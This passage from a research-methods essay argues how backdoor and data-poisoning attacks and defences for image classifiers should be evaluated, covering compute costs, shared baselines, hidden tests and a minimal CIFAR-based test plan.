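The most obvious objection to repeating every experiment is the computing time. The comparison by Abad and colleagues covered 15 defences, five attacks, four networks and three datasets. Its 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each, not counting runs that timed out. The whole project used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, yet the researchers repeated only one experiment ten times. Running everything five times would have taken about 850 days.

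One proposal is a public list of baseline results that every paper would report. If the list already covered ten attacks and 15 defences, the developers of a new defence would only need to test it against the ten attacks, instead of rerunning all 150 pairs. BackdoorBench already offers something similar, with results for 12 attacks against 16 defences. Such a list saves work only if everyone uses the same settings, because small changes to the training procedure can alter the results considerably.

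Another objection is that a new attack may be valuable as a proof of concept. *HAMLOCK* argues that its aim is to start research on a new kind of threat, not to defeat every future defence. This is fair, since one working example is enough to show that an attack is possible, and defenders benefit from learning about it early, even if an existing method turns out to stop it. But a paper that also calls its attack stealthy or robust needs the extra tests.

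Tajalli and colleagues raise a different problem, that attackers can optimise against any fixed benchmark. WaNet's tuning against Neural Cleanse and Grond's against the channel bound are small examples. If every paper had to pass the same eight tests, researchers would soon design attacks to pass them.

Tajalli and colleagues recommend a varied set of measurements that others can extend. Hidden tests, like those in the TrojAI programme, would also help. Readers can apply a simple version of a hidden test by giving more weight to results against defences published after the attack, because its inventors couldn't have tuned it against them.

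### A smaller set of tests

A group with one graphics processor can still cover most of the checklist. For a data-poisoning attack, a reasonable minimum would be:

- **Datasets and network:** CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a ResNet18
- **Attacks:** the new attack, and BadNets as a control
- **Poisoning rates:** 0.3% and 5% (for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, 0.7% instead of 5%)
- **Runs:** three for each combination, plus three clean networks per dataset
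- **Defences:** CT for training images, IBD-PSC for incoming images, ANP for pruning and FT-SAM for fine-tuning

This requires 24 backdoored networks and six clean ones. Applying four defences to each network adds 120 runs, for a total of 150. At the survey's average of an hour and a half per experiment, these would take about nine days of computing. The actual time should be lower because the survey's average includes ImageNet-1K.

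All four defences worked well against BadNets in the tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, so if one fails against BadNets here, that would suggest a mistake in the set-up. When the attacker supplies a finished model, CLP could replace CT, because CLP needs only the model's weights.

Using three runs is a compromise that reduces the chance of missing an inconsistent result but doesn't eliminate it. Two of the five WaNet runs by Tajalli and colleagues produced a weaker backdoor. If 40% of all runs do so, the problem would go unseen 60% of the time with one run and 22% of the time (0.6³) with three.

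A defence paper could run an evaluation of similar size using BadNets, Blend, Adap-Blend and Narcissus, plus unpoisoned data and one serious adaptive attack. Neither evaluation covers transformers or large images. If time remains, one run on a pre-trained transformer and one on a subset of ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels would probably be more informative than a fourth run on CIFAR-10.
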